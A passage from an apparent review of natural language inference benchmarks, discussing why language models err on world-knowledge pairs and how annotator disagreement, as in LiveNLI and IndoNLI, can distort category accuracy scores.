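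Some errors of the first kind occur because a model fails to use knowledge it has. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could identify which of two historical events came first. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 performed at about chance level. Other models improved when the events were further apart, but still had trouble with gaps of 30 or 100 years, even though models could often date the events correctly, which is enough to determine their order.

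Adding the relevant fact to the premise is a simple way to find the cause of an error. If a model fails to infer "Patrick lives in Pakistan" from "Patrick lives in Lahore" but succeeds with "Patrick lives in Lahore, a city in Pakistan", it either lacked the fact or failed to recall it. If it still fails, the error has another cause.

Ma and Miyao interpret their results as the second kind of error. They argue that the models are biased toward predicting that projects succeed, and that this bias overrides the premise. In support, they report that the models were right 46% of the time about interrupted journeys to a goal, such as crossing a street, but only 18% of the time about interrupted acts of creation. A bias toward predicting that builders finish their work could explain the difference.

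Word overlap is a simpler explanation for most of the errors, however. Nearly all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise, so a model that relies on overlap would also answer "entailment". The difference between types of verb is better evidence that models rely on expectations, but only 8 of the 100 verbs describe journeys to a goal. A stronger test would include projects that people expect to fail, such as a toddler building a cathedral. A model that relies on expectations should be less likely to infer that the toddler finished the cathedral, while a model that relies on overlap should treat the toddler and the carpenter alike.

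A single world knowledge tag can include both kinds of pair. In one IndoNLI example, the premise is that a footballer was born in Aceh and plays for Persija, and the hypothesis is that he spent his youth in Jakarta. The gold label is neutral. Knowledge that Persija is a Jakarta club might lead a model to answer "entailment", while a model without that knowledge would not be misled in this way. Nearly half of IndoNLI's world knowledge pairs are neutral, so a high score in this category doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned many facts.

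### When people disagree about the label

People also bring different expectations to a premise. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) presents LiveNLI, a dataset with at least ten new labels for each of 122 MultiNLI pairs. The 48 annotators could choose more than one label and had to explain every choice.

The original annotators disagreed on 110 of the pairs. They were unanimous on the other 12, but the new annotators disagreed about those too. In one of the 12, the premise is about wax models of river gods on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators answered "neutral". In LiveNLI, neutral got 73% of the weight, entailment 23% and contradiction 4%.

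The explanations show that the minority had not simply misread the pair. One annotator chose neutral because the premise doesn't mention visitor numbers. Another chose entailment because museums generally attract many people. A third chose both entailment and contradiction, reasoning that a museum could hardly stay open without thousands of visitors, but that a large one might have more interesting things to see. *LiTEx* would class the last two explanations as reasoning from world knowledge, because they rely on what museums are usually like.

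The question may have encouraged such answers. Annotators judged whether the statement was "most likely" true or false, which could lead them to consider what usually happens. Still, the dispute is about how much a reader may assume, which the usual definitions of the three labels don't specify. Jiang and colleagues found only six responses, on three pairs, in which the annotator had clearly misread the sentences.

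Annotators disagreed most often about what was likely, in at least 46 of the 122 pairs, and next most often about the meaning of a particular word. Some also judged different parts of the same hypothesis. Only about five pairs involved disagreement about time. These numbers don't represent MultiNLI as a whole, since Jiang and colleagues chose most of the pairs because people had disagreed about them. But they suggest that disputed labels are a bigger problem for categories involving knowledge and common sense than for most others.

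Disputed labels can make a category look hard even if a model reasons equally well in all of them. Let *d* be the share of disputed pairs in a category, *a* the model's accuracy on the undisputed pairs, and *g* the share of disputed pairs on which it happens to choose the gold label. Then

accuracy = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dg*.

Suppose a model gets 90% of undisputed pairs right in every category and matches the gold label on half of the disputed ones. These shares of disputed pairs are invented:

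| Category | Disputed pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 5% | 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88% |
| World knowledge | 30% | 0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 50 = 78% |

The ten-point gap comes entirely from the labels, although it looks like a weakness in world knowledge. Training the model on more facts would not close it.

Human scores for each category would help detect this. If people also scored ten points lower on world knowledge, the labels would be the more likely cause. Mahendra and colleagues had three people label the same 650 Indonesian pairs, and the majority answer matched the gold label 89.1% of the time. But the table of category results gives scores only for the models, so we can't tell whether people also found time and common sense harder.
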